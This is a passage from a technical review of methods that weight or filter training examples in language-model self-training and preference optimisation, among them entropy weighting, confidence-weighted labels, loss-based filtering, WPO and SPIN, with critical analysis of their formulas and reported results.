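Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't show that uncertain examples make good training data in general. EAST checks solutions against known answers, so wrong solutions are used only in DPO and KTO, as examples of what to avoid. When the answers split 4, 2 and 2, at least half of the solutions are wrong, but none is mislabelled. High entropy therefore indicates a difficult question rather than a wrong label. A solution can still reach the right answer through faulty working, and that probably happens more often when the model is guessing.

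### Which kind of difficulty

Entropy is only one measure of difficulty, and it can differ between questions with the same failure rate. If a model gets each of two questions right once in eight attempts, its seven wrong solutions might all give the same answer on the first question but seven different answers on the second. The failure rate is 7/8 for both, but the entropy is 0.38 for the first and 2.08 for the second, so EAST with a = 1 gives the second question 5.5 times the weight of the first.

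Wang and colleagues intended this, arguing that language models are hard to correct when they are confident, so effort on "stubborn" questions is largely wasted. To check, they replaced entropy with two other measures, the failure rate and the share of the most common wrong answer, and averaged the results over the same three exponents for each. Entropy did best on both benchmarks, and the wrong-answer share, which favours repeated mistakes, did worst. This test is fairer than the one against unweighted training because all three measures had the same number of tries, but it covers only SFT on the 1B model.

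*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice and weights each question by the model's failure rate. Its training solutions come from a much larger model and have been cleaned, so the model being trained supplies only the weight. The model being trained attempts each question twice just before the update, and the weight is the share of attempts that fail (0, 0.5 or 1). A question that it always gets wrong has full weight, whether or not its wrong answers differ. EAST would have to discard that question because the model has no correct solution of its own.

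A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, before either kind of training. It scored 57.4% after training with these weights and 52.2% after plain SFT. Most of the advantage in this case came from avoiding the drop that plain SFT caused, which fits the idea that imitating another model's solutions does more harm than good on problems a model has already mastered.

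### More weight to confident labels

When nobody has checked the labels, high entropy can also mean that the label is wrong, so high-entropy examples get less weight instead of more. *Improving Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning via Entropy-Weighted Confidence Integration of Anchor-Positive Pairs* (2026) uses a model's own guesses as labels for unlabelled data. It gives an example a weight of one up to a threshold entropy, above which the weight falls linearly towards a minimum.

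Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, apply the same principle to preference pairs, and call the method Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). Their main experiments use response pairs from existing datasets, so they aren't self-training, but the problem of unreliable labels is the same. People label 30% of the pairs. A small model, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, learns from those labels to give every response a score s, and then labels the remaining 70% itself. A larger model trains on the small model's labels, and each pair has the weight

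w = 2 · (σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by 1, and 0.91 when they differ by 3. CW-PO drops no pairs, so it is weighting and not filtering.

A simple argument supports this formula. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(s⁺ − s⁻) is the small model's estimate q of the probability that its label is right, so the weight equals 2q − 1. Training on the pair in both orders, with weight q on the given order and 1 − q on the reverse, gives a loss whose slope with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − q. At the start of training, m is zero and the slope is −(2q − 1)/2, the same slope that DPO gives with a weight of 2q − 1.

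Later in training, the two-sided loss stops widening the margin once σ(m) reaches q, which happens at a margin of about 1.1 when q = 0.75. The weighted loss keeps widening it. A small weight slows learning from a doubtful label but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move.

The argument also assumes that q is accurate. The small models matched the human labels on only 63% to 69% of the pairs, and they sometimes assigned the opposite label with high confidence. In one pair, a user wants to evade taxes and neither response makes sense, but the small model reversed the human preference with a weight of 0.9999.

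### Does confidence weighting beat a filter?

Afzali and colleagues measured success by the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the one from its SFT starting point. They compared CW-PO with filters on two pairs of models and three versions of a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average share was 63.8% when all the small model's labels counted equally, 68.5% with a filter that kept the most confident 30% of labels, and 72.3% with CW-PO's confidence weights.

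These scores may not be comparable. For what appears to be the same run on human labels, with both parts of the dataset combined, the paper reports both 64.4 and 71.5 for OPT-1.3B, and both 61.8 and 71.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. It lists the equal-weight and filtered scores with the lower figures, but the CW-PO scores on that dataset, 69.9 and 75.2, with the higher ones.

Afzali and colleagues also tried a milder weight, σ(s⁺ − s⁻), which never gives one pair more than twice the weight of another. It averaged 69.4 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 60.8 for equal weights. Such a small change in the weights is unlikely to add 8.6 points, so some other difference between the runs probably accounts for part of the gain here too. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

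Their more striking conclusion, that a small model's labels can work better than human ones, is also questionable because the large models being compared had different starting points. Each one first went through SFT on the responses that its own labeller preferred, and the score measures improvement over the resulting model. If the small model's choices produced a worse starting model, that model had more room to improve.

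Confidence weighting failed in the experiment most relevant to self-training. Afzali and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write new response pairs throughout training and a small model label them. On a scale where 50 means no change, the score on the helpfulness and harmlessness data was 55.1 with confidence weights, 56.3 with unweighted labels from a small model, and 85.3 with a dedicated reward model as the judge. On a summarisation task the three scores were 46.2, 44.1 and 66.9, so training on the small model's labels left the Qwen model slightly worse than it began. The small model had learned from older responses by other models, which were unlike the new ones, and its confidence did not indicate whether its labels were still right.

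### Judging self-made preference labels

Three further methods estimate the reliability of preference labels inside the self-training loop. All three work mainly by filtering.

*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Uncertainty-enhanced Preference Optimization (UPO). In each round, the model writes at least four responses to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and high-ranked responses are paired with low-ranked ones. A separate classifier then predicts whether the preferred response in each pair really is better. It makes ten predictions using dropout, which switches off a different random part of its network each time. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the ten predictions. The lower the uncertainty, the more likely UPO is to sample the pair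 for training. UPO also deliberately samples a few unreliable pairs, according to the 2024 version of the paper.

That measure captures how much the ten predictions disagree, not how likely the label is to be wrong. If five predictions put the probability that the label is right at 0.95 and five put it at 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.49. If all ten put it at 0.5, the uncertainty is zero and the pair counts as fully reliable, even though the predictions favor neither response. The pair also counts as fully reliable if all ten put it at 0.05, even though every prediction then indicates that the label is probably wrong.

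After sampling, UPO also applies graded weights. It trains on each pair in both orders, with weight 1 − α on the given order and α on the reverse, as in the two-sided loss above. By the paper's description, α should be low for a reliable pair, but the printed formula is α = 1/(P + 1), where P is the pair's sampling probability. Since P is at most 1, α can't fall below 0.5. With thousands of pairs, P is close to zero and α is close to one, which would teach the model to prefer the rejected responses. The experiments presumably used a different formula.

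Most of UPO's gain seems to come from the sampling. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a stronger model, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% with full UPO, 10.8% without the estimator and 12.7% without α. The 0.3-point difference from removing α corresponds to fewer than three instructions. The gap in reward, a simpler signal, may be nearly as good as the estimator for choosing pairs. In a check on pairs of known quality, sampling by uncertainty lowered the share of wrong labels by more than 20% compared with random choice, but by only about 3% compared with taking the pair with the largest gap in reward.

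*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no separate reward model. A language model can judge a pair of its own responses by answering a prompt that asks which is better, or by comparing its implicit rewards for the two. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, these two judgments disagreed on about half of the pairs, as would be expected by chance. The method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains with DPO only on the pairs where the judgments agree, and it repeats this filtering at every training step with the latest version of the model. An additional loss term trains the model to make the two judgments agree.

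Agreement between the two judges is informative if they make independent mistakes. Independent judges that are each right 65% of the time agree on 54.5% of the pairs and are right on 78% of those. But a model's two judges share its parameters, and the additional loss makes them more alike. If they always made the same mistakes, their agreement would not be informative. Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested the judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known preferences, and found that they were more accurate where they agreed than either was overall.

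After three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding training left it at 10.7%. Repeating the last round without selecting pairs by agreement gave 22.4%, and repeating it without the consistency loss gave 22.7%. Selecting pairs by agreement therefore contributed about 2.5 points in that round and does not explain the rest of the improvement.

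*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin as its measure of confidence. After a first round of ordinary training on a labelled dataset, it computes how far that round widened each pair's margin. It keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest margins and replaces the rest with model-written pairs, also selected for the largest margins. This hard filter has the opposite effect to DPO's built-in factor, which is largest for the low-margin pairs that SeRA removes.

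Which of the two is right depends on why the margin is low. If the labels are sound, a low margin marks a difficult pair, and SeRA throws away useful data. If some labels are wrong at random, the mistakes form no pattern, so the model tends to learn the correct pairs first, leaving the wrong ones with lower margins. Ko and colleagues tested the second case by swapping 20% and then 40% of the labels in a dataset. SeRA beat DPO on most of the benchmarks, and its lead was larger than with the original labels. On a dataset with ordinary human labels, the filter alone scored 65.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO repeated over several rounds. Adding the self-written pairs raised the score by another 0.7.

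Since the model selects its own training data, SeRA can strengthen whatever bias the model already has. Ko and colleagues acknowledge this risk and blend each margin with the one from the previous round, weighting them 70% and 30%. This smooths out errors that come and go between rounds but does little about errors that persist.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The baker in the earlier example buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 30. Suppose the model now answers 44 in seven of eight attempts, because it miscalculates 7 × 12 as 74, and gives the correct answer, 54, only once.

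If the answer is known, weighting by entropy and weighting by failure rate both train on the correct solution and differ only in speed. When the model answers 54 correctly once in eight attempts, EAST computes an entropy of 0.38. It would compute the same value for seven correct answers in eight, so it gives the two questions equal weights, although their failure rates are 0.875 and 0.125. Even with equal weights, training pushes the model seven times as strongly towards a correct answer with probability 1/8 as towards one with probability 7/8, so EAST still does something to correct the mistake. If the model never reached 54, EAST would drop the question, and only a method with a solution from elsewhere could correct the error.

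Suppose instead that the correct answer is unknown and the most common answer serves as the label. The model then trains on the wrong answer 44 under both rules. If the confidence rule sets the weight to 2q − 1, where q is the share of solutions that agree with the label, this question gets 0.75 and the question with the 4, 2, 2 split gets zero, so all the weight goes to the mistake. The entropy rule gives the mistake a weight of only 0.53, but it gives 1.47 to the other question, where just half the solutions agree with the label. Across a whole dataset, the confidence rule is the better choice if widely shared answers are usually right, but it doesn't help on the questions where they are wrong.

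The preference methods have the same problem when one response in a pair ends in 44 and the other in 54. UPO samples the pair readily if the estimator's ten predictions agree, whichever response they favour. SCIR keeps it if both of the model's judges prefer 44, and SeRA keeps it if earlier training has already widened the margin in favour of 44. DPO's built-in factor offers some protection within a round, since it shrinks as the margin grows. But UPO and SeRA use the latest model as the reference for the next round, which resets the margin to zero and the factor to 0.5, so the same mistake can regain its full initial weight in every round.

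CW-PO is more likely to succeed here because its judge is a different model and may correctly prefer 84 as the answer to 7 × 12. If it does so with high confidence, the pair gets a weight near one in the right direction. If the judge has learned the same mistake and is equally confident, the pair gets the same weight in the wrong direction, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

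## When correct responses are still unlike the target data

A response can receive full reward, with every judge confident, and still be a poor training example. The response that answers the baker's question by counting is correct, but few solutions in an approved set would resemble it.

### Offset and incorrectness

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the probability of a response y in the target data and p(y) its probability in the training data. The *distribution offset* is the gap between p and q across all responses. The ratio q(y)/p(y) gives the direction of the gap for a single response. A response with a ratio of 0.5 is twice as common in the training data as in the target data, and one with a ratio of 2 is half as common.

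Correctness is a property of a single response to a single question. If the target data contain no wrong responses, q is zero for any such response, so wrong responses are technically one source of offset. The rest of the offset is among the correct responses, where an answer checker cannot detect it. Wrong responses and offset among correct ones need different tests, because a wrong response can look typical. For example, "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 30 = 44" differs from a good solution by only a few digits.

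Jiang and colleagues examined solutions to GSM8K questions that had the right final answer but were highly atypical by their measure. Some gave the answer with no working, and some had so much repetition that the working was hard to find. Others were right by accident. In one, the model had to work out what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. It multiplied 12 by 50 to get "600 minutes", converted that to 10 hours, and concluded that Weng earned $10. A check of the working would have marked this solution wrong, so whether a solution counts as offset or incorrect depends partly on how much of it is checked.

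### The importance-weighting identity

If p and q were both known, weights could remove the offset exactly. For any quantity f(y), such as the SFT loss,

Σ q(y) · f(y) = Σ p(y) · [q(y)/p(y)] · f(y)

The left side is the average of f over the target data. The right side is the average of f over the training data, with each response weighted by q(y)/p(y). The two are equal because p(y) cancels.

Suppose the target data contain the plain response to the baker's question 90% of the time, the counting response 10% of the time, and the wrong one never. The model writes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, so their weights are 1.8, 0.5 and 0. Among a thousand responses from the model, the 500 plain ones count as 900, the 200 counting ones as 100, and the 300 wrong ones as 0.

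The identity requires p to be positive wherever q is. A language model meets this condition in principle, since it gives every possible response some probability. But a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a sample of practical size, and reweighting cannot add a response that was never sampled.

For text, the numerator is hard to estimate. When the model wrote the response itself, p is the product of the probabilities it gave each token. But nobody can compute the probability that a competent person would write one exact solution, and the target data usually contain only one example per prompt. *GFT* (2026) uses the crudest estimate, which gives the recorded response a probability of one and every other response zero. The ratio is then zero for any response that doesn't match the recorded one word for word. For a recorded response of 100 tokens,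 each with a probability of 0.9 under the model, the ratio is about 38,000. *GFT* uses this ratio to analyse the SFT gradient, but it would be useless for grading synthetic responses.

One way around the problem is to change the target data to be more like the model's own output. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses the ratio only to interpret the mismatch between a fixed dataset and the model, then trains a second model to rewrite the dataset's responses in a form that the first would more readily produce.

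Another is to estimate the unknown probabilities with a separate language model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Language Model-Driven Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation systems without any translated sentence pairs. For a real German sentence y, a reverse model wrote an English sentence x, and the forward model learned to turn x back into y. Each synthetic pair had the weight

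W = [P(y) / P(y;θ)] · P(x) · P(y|x;θ)

where P(y) and P(x) come from language models trained on ordinary German and English, and θ marks the translation model's own estimates. A sentence that the translation model overrates loses weight, and so does an unnatural x. When the researchers changed "small computers" to "low computers" in one synthetic sentence, its final weight fell from 0.723 to 0.688. Raw sentence probabilities differ by many orders of magnitude, so they took the logarithm of W, subtracted the mean, and squeezed the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid.

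The weights seem to have helped. Without them, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 28.9 to 26.1 for German to English and from 23.6 to 19.8 for English to German. By Bayes' rule, W equals P(y) · P(x|y;θ), the target probability of the pair. It is not a true importance weight because it leaves out the reverse model's probability of generating x. It also counts P(y) twice, since common sentences already appear more often in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that complex and uncommon sentences get lower weights.

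### Filtering by loss

Importance Weighting-based Self-Improvement (IWSI), which Jiang and colleagues presented at AAAI 2025, replaces the unknown ratio with one that is easy to compute. It needs questions without answers and a trusted set of human-written solutions no larger than 5% of the training set.

1. The model, Llama 3 8B, writes 15 solutions to each question.
2. A majority vote picks the most common final answer, and IWSI keeps every solution that reaches it.
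3. The model, before any training, computes its SFT loss on each kept solution and its average loss on the trusted set. The ratio is w′ = mean trusted-set loss ÷ example loss.
4. If w′ is below one, IWSI replaces it with 1/w′. A solution with half the trusted set's loss and one with double the loss both end up with a value of 2.
5. IWSI drops the 20% of solutions with the highest folded values and trains on the rest with equal weights.

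The formula comes from an earlier method that trains a network to choose weights so that the weighted average loss on the training data matches the average loss on the trusted data. With a single training example, w′ is the only weight that achieves this. Jiang and colleagues reason that if the two distributions were identical, weights of one would make the losses match, so the further w′ is from one, the greater the offset between them.

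They tested IWSI on six datasets, two each of arithmetic word problems, questions about whether one statement follows from another, and common-sense questions. The table gives average accuracy over the six. Some outputs contain the phrase "The answer is" more than once. The main results use the answer after the last occurrence, and the right-hand column, from the appendix, uses the answer after the first. Each filter keeps 80% of the solutions left after the vote.

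| Training data | Last answer | First answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 34.0 | 53.9 |
| Vote, then entropy filter | 35.2 | 54.6 |
| Vote, then the model's own ratings | 38.7 | 55.7 |
| Vote, then w′ as a weight | 34.2 | 54.6 |
| Vote, then IWSI's filter | 40.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote, then an outside reward model | 40.4 | 55.5 |

Without training, Llama 3 8B scored 22.1 on the first measure. IWSI's filter adds 6.4 points to majority voting and matches a reward model that other researchers trained on human preferences.

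The right-hand column shows that about 4 of the 6.4 points gained with IWSI's filter come from the model replacing fewer correct answers with different ones, and only 2.4 from better first answers. After training on majority-vote data, the model often gives a correct answer, keeps writing, and ends with a different one, which lowers its score by 19.9 points on balance. With the filter, the loss is 15.9 points. On the word-problem set SVAMP, where the filter gains most, its lead falls from 17.7 points to 1.6 when first answers are scored. By the main measure, every method scored below 28% on the two inference sets, where guessing among three options would give 33%. Learning to stop after the answer is a real improvement, and it fits the idea of offset because human solutions do stop, but it is a narrower result than better reasoning.

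The trusted solutions were also more useful as training data than as a standard of comparison. When Jiang and colleagues added them to the training set, filtering by the model's own ratings averaged 43.9, compared with 40.4 for IWSI without this addition. IWSI with the same addition reached 45.9, two points higher than filtering by the model's ratings.

### The same ratio as a weight

The weighted version, IWSI-w, keeps all the majority-vote solutions and multiplies each one's loss by w′, with large values capped. This looks more like textbook importance weighting than the filter does, but it averaged only 0.2 points higher than voting across the six tasks. Even that gain depends on GSM8K, where IWSI-w scored 37.0 against 27.9 for voting. It did worse than voting on four of the other five tasks.

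Jiang and colleagues blame the roughness of the estimate. The filter uses w′ only to rank solutions, whereas the weighted loss takes its exact value seriously. There is a more specific problem. Before the cap applies, w′ times the example's loss is

(mean trusted loss ÷ example loss) × example loss = mean trusted loss

which is the same number for every example. The table shows three solutions when the mean trusted loss is 1.2.

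| Example loss | w′ | Folded value | w′ × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |

Solutions with equal weighted losses can still influence training unequally, because training follows the gradient. The first solution gets four times the weight of the last, although the filter scores them as equally far from the trusted set. The middle solution, which the filter ranks as ideal, gets half the weight of the first. IWSI-w therefore favours solutions the model already predicts well. If each solution is treated as a single choice with its own score, the first and last solutions' losses of 0.6 and 2.4 correspond to probabilities of 0.55 and 0.09, and the unweighted gradients on their scores have magnitudes of 0.45 and 0.91. Weighting changes these to 0.90 and 0.45, so the first solution has about twice the influence of the last instead of half.

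Training with a weight that falls in both directions, such as one divided by the folded value, would distinguish this explanation from Jiang and colleagues', but they report no such run.

Other work supports the opposite emphasis, giving less weight to examples the model has already mastered. Wen and colleagues write SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, then replace that baseline with the model's chance of success. Each example is then weighted by one minus that chance, which is the model's failure rate, so mastered examples count for almost nothing. *TailSFT* (2026) ignores a response once the model fits it well enough. It analyses two cutoffs in a simplified setting, one at a fixed probability and one at a multiple of the response's original probability. The paper favours the relative cutoff because the fixed one can do worse than plain SFT.

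Some evidence supports a weight in the same direction as w′. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) uses Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token, and reports gains over plain SFT on nearly all its mathematics tests. But in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.7% with DFT on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 11.3% before training and 22.1% with plain SFT.

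### Does loss measure offset at all?

The ratio w′ compares two losses under one model and doesn't estimate how likely the target distribution is to produce a response. A solution in an odd style, or in notation the model wasn't trained on, can therefore get a perfect score without resembling the target data if its loss happens to match the trusted set's average of 1.2.

Loss probably does pick up the most obvious defects. Jiang and colleagues give an example question about saving for a wallet, where the solution with the highest folded value, 2.13, kept restating the question and its own results. The trusted solutions for GSM8K had a mean loss of 2.06, so this solution's loss was either about 0.97 or about 4.4. The lower figure is more likely because repeated text is easy to predict. If so, the filter would remove the solution, while IWSI-w would give it more than twice the weight of a typical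 one. The average results are consistent with this. After training with IWSI-w, the model lost 20.4 points by changing answers it had first gotten right, slightly more than with majority voting alone.

More direct measures of resemblance give mixed results. Jiang and colleagues used a separate model to score how close in meaning the model's answers were to the trusted ones, before and after IWSI. Similarity rose on five of the six tasks, by between 0.6 and 2.5 points out of 100, but fell slightly on GSM8K, from 95.1 to 94.8. Vocabulary variety on GSM8K also fell, from 40.9 to 39.1, moving further from the human level of 46.7. Yet the losses of the model's new GSM8K solutions moved much closer to those of the trusted set. So a model can narrow the gap in loss without becoming more like the target data in other respects. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on majority-vote data alone,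 so even the five increases may not come from the filter.

Some of the filter's benefit may come from removing wrong answers. The training data had passed only a vote, and the share of right answers tended to fall as the folded value rose, so dropping the most untypical fifth must have removed a disproportionate number of wrong answers. The folded value doesn't only track correctness, however, since both right and wrong answers appeared at every level. Running IWSI on solutions already checked against an answer key would show how much offset matters by itself.

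The choice of trusted solutions made little difference. Six random subsets of 50 or 100 solutions gave GSM8K accuracies between 36.5% and 37.0%. But accuracy declined when Jiang and colleagues ran several rounds, with each model training on the previous one's filtered output. The decline was slower with IWSI than with filtering by the model's own ratings.

### Weighting towards the current model

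In preference training, the wanted distribution can be the current model's own. Many preference datasets contain pairs written by other models. Training on such a pair may teach the model to avoid a response that it would never have written. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), from Zhou and colleagues, gives more weight to pairs that the current model might plausibly produce. As described earlier, the weight in its basic form is the product of the two responses' probabilities, and it multiplies the DPO loss:

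w(y⁺) · w(y⁻) · log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

As in RIFT's penalty, the probability of a whole response would be tiny for long responses, so Zhou and colleagues weight each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, whatever its length.

A second adjustment deals with prompts on which the model is unsure. Even its own responses then have low token probabilities, and would get low weights for no good reason. WPO divides each token's probability by the probability that a token drawn from the model would have on average:

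w(y) = exp( (1/|y|) Σₜ log [ π(yₜ) / Σᵥ π(v)² ] )

Here |y| is the number of tokens, π(yₜ) is the probability of the token at position t given everything before it, and v runs over the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the divisor is also 0.5, and either choice counts as 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the divisor is 0.82, and the two choices count as 1.10 and 0.12.

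Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. The scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. For each prompt, the "mixed" data contain five responses from the model's own starting point and one from GPT-4-turbo.

| Model | Data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Other models' responses | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Other models' responses | 28.2 | 33.8 |
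| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixed | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The last gain is not much larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Most responses in the mixed data already come from the model, which leaves less offset to correct, so WPO's advantage should be smaller there. For Llama, the advantage fell from 5.6 points on other models' responses to 1.6 on mixed data, but for Mistral it rose slightly, from 3.8 to 4.1. Without the adjustment for uncertainty, WPO scored 22.0 in the setting of the first row, which kept less than half of its gain over DPO.

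A further experiment helps explain why favouring likely responses works in WPO but failed in IWSI-w. Zhou and colleagues tried weighting each pair by the probability of only one of its responses. Using the rejected response alone did about as well as full WPO. Using the preferred response alone did worse than WPO in every setting and worse than unweighted DPO in most. The model learns little from imitating a response it already writes, but penalising a bad response it actually writes changes its behaviour.

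Responses similar to the current model's own aren't always better training data. Mistral did slightly better when trained on other models' responses than on its own, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the low quality of its own responses.

### The missing denominator

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO's weight is only half of an importance weight. If a model μ wrote the dataset and π is the current model, the identity requires

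[π(y⁺) · π(y⁻)] / [μ(y⁺) · μ(y⁻)]

WPO uses the numerator alone, which is right only if μ was equally likely to write every response. Suppose the current model would write pair A with probability 0.02 and pair B with probability 0.01, and μ wrote them with probabilities 0.04 and 0.002. WPO gives A twice the weight of B, but the true ratios are 0.5 and 5, so B should have ten times the weight of A.

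Zhou and colleagues' derivation is internally consistent, because it describes sampling from the current model and keeping only the pairs in the dataset. But μ determined which pairs those are. A style that μ favoured will appear in many different pairs, each with its own weight, so the style remains overrepresented. The adjustment for uncertainty doesn't fix this, since its divisor depends on the current model, not μ.

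Ackermann and colleagues still call the weight a reasonable heuristic and say it consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but their results are less favourable. WPO beat DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three, and the average difference was 0.1 points. It won three of four summarisation tests, by 1.0 to 3.3 points, and lost both chatbot tests, by 1.5 and 3.1 points. Only one of the six settings had more than one random seed.

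WPO also had little to correct in these experiments. The starting model had written the training pairs, so μ and π were the same at the first step and every true ratio was one. At that step plain DPO was correct, and any differences between WPO's weights were errors. The same is true at the start of each round of self-training when the model trains on pairs it has just written.

Self-training has the advantage that the denominator μ is known, because the developer can keep the model that wrote the responses. When a dataset includes responses from GPT-4, as Zhou and colleagues' did, μ is unavailable, and treating it as constant may be the best option. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the full ratio to SFT data to bring the data closer to the responses the model will write during later reinforcement learning.

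Ratios of whole-response probabilities vary enormously, so even a correct ratio may not be usable as a weight. Ackermann and colleagues use the ratio to retrain a reward model as the language model moves away from its starting point. They first raise it to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of 1.014. In a test with one seed, their method increased a small summarisation model's win rate from 59.6% to between 68.6% and 71.7%. But they also made each stage's starting model the new reference model, and this change alone gave 67.5%, so the nearly flat weights account for at most a few points of the increase.

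### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses a similar ratio to weight good responses for imitation. SFT maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that supplied the data. To tighten it, the paper weights each good response y by q̃(y)/π_ref(y), where q̃ is a distribution between the reference model π_ref and the current model.

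Suppose a response with a reward of 1 has become three times as likely as it was under the reference model. Its true contribution to the expected reward, averaged over the reference model's responses, is 3, and plain SFT's lower bound on that contribution is 1 + log 3, about 2.1. If q̃ makes the response twice as likely as the reference model does, the lower bound rises to 2 × (1 + log 1.5), about 2.8. Setting q̃ equal to the current model would close the gap, but the weights would then vary too much, so Qin and Springenberg limit them. Zhu, Xie and colleagues, who reproduced the method with the current model in place of q̃, give the limits as 0.2 and 1.8, which means no response or token can count more than nine times as much as another.

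When the source of the data is unknown, Qin and Springenberg estimate π_ref by training a model to imitate the whole dataset. If training then starts from this reference model, all the weights begin at one. They grow for the examples the model has learned fastest, so the method favors well-predicted examples, as IWSI-w does.

Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME (20 of 30 questions) with the weights, and better results than plain SFT on the same data. Two other groups got worse results with the weights than with plain SFT, though both were testing the method as a rival to their own. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.1% on MATH-500 with the weights and 8.7% with plain SFT. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen model that scored 17.6% on the 2024 AIME with the weights and 22.1% without them. Its score on IFEval, which tests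 whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output, fell from 73.9% before training to 54.4% with plain SFT and 43.9% with the weights.

Proximal SFT, an alternative from Zhu, Xie and colleagues, also weights each token by a probability ratio. It compares the current model with a recent copy of itself and sets the weight to zero once the token has become 1.28 times as likely. This kept the IFEval score at 73.0% and raised the AIME score to 19.4%. Much of the protection on IFEval may come from smaller updates, since plain SFT at a quarter of its original learning rate scored 68.9% on IFEval and 21.3% on the AIME.

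## Training a model to tell target responses from its own

The ratio q(y)/p(y) would correct the distribution offset exactly, but it is hard to compute for text. A model can learn it indirectly from an easier task, telling target responses from synthetic ones. If a style is nine times as common among target responses as among synthetic ones, a good classifier shown equal numbers of both gives odds of nine to one that a response in that style is a target. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this kind of comparison, called Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), in which the language model itself is the classifier.

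### The objective and its optimum

SPIN needs only prompts with target responses. In each round, the current model π_t writes its own response y⁻ to every prompt, and then trains to prefer the target response y⁺. A frozen copy of π_t is the reference model. The loss for a pair is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), with the margin

m = β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_t(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_t(y⁻|x)]

This is the DPO loss with two differences. The target response counts as better by definition, so no judge compares the two responses, and the reference model changes every round. Chen and colleagues' theory allows other decreasing, convex losses. They chose the logistic loss because a linear loss, −m, has no lower limit.

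Write q for the target distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that a model that already matches q minimises the loss by staying where it is, whatever β is. If the model doesn't match q, there is some β for which staying put is not optimal. When training minimises the logistic loss completely, the next model is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [q(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^(1/β)

The bracket is the importance ratio. At β = 1, π_t cancels and the model reaches the target distribution in a single round.

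By Chen and colleagues' formula, each round multiplies the gap between the model's log-odds and the target's by 1 − 1/β. Repeated rounds therefore converge to the target only if β is above 0.5, a condition missing from the paper's conclusion that they converge. In the baker example, the wrong response disappears in the first round because its target probability is zero. The table shows how the probability of the plain response changes from its starting value of 0.5, with a target of 0.9.

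| β | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization for LLM Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data* (Yang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.1 in its self-play experiments. Real training runs at that value don't swing like this, presumably because they stop long before the loss reaches its minimum. If so, their stability depends on small steps and few passes over the data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

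The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on the same dataset. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 prompts raised its average on a six-test leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. Further SFT on the full dataset added less than one point. Chen and colleagues call the targets human data, but the targets came from dialogues written by OpenAI's models, so SPIN was partly transferring a stronger model's behaviour.

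### Does SPIN break down as it succeeds?

Later papers argue that SPIN undermines itself. The argument has four steps:

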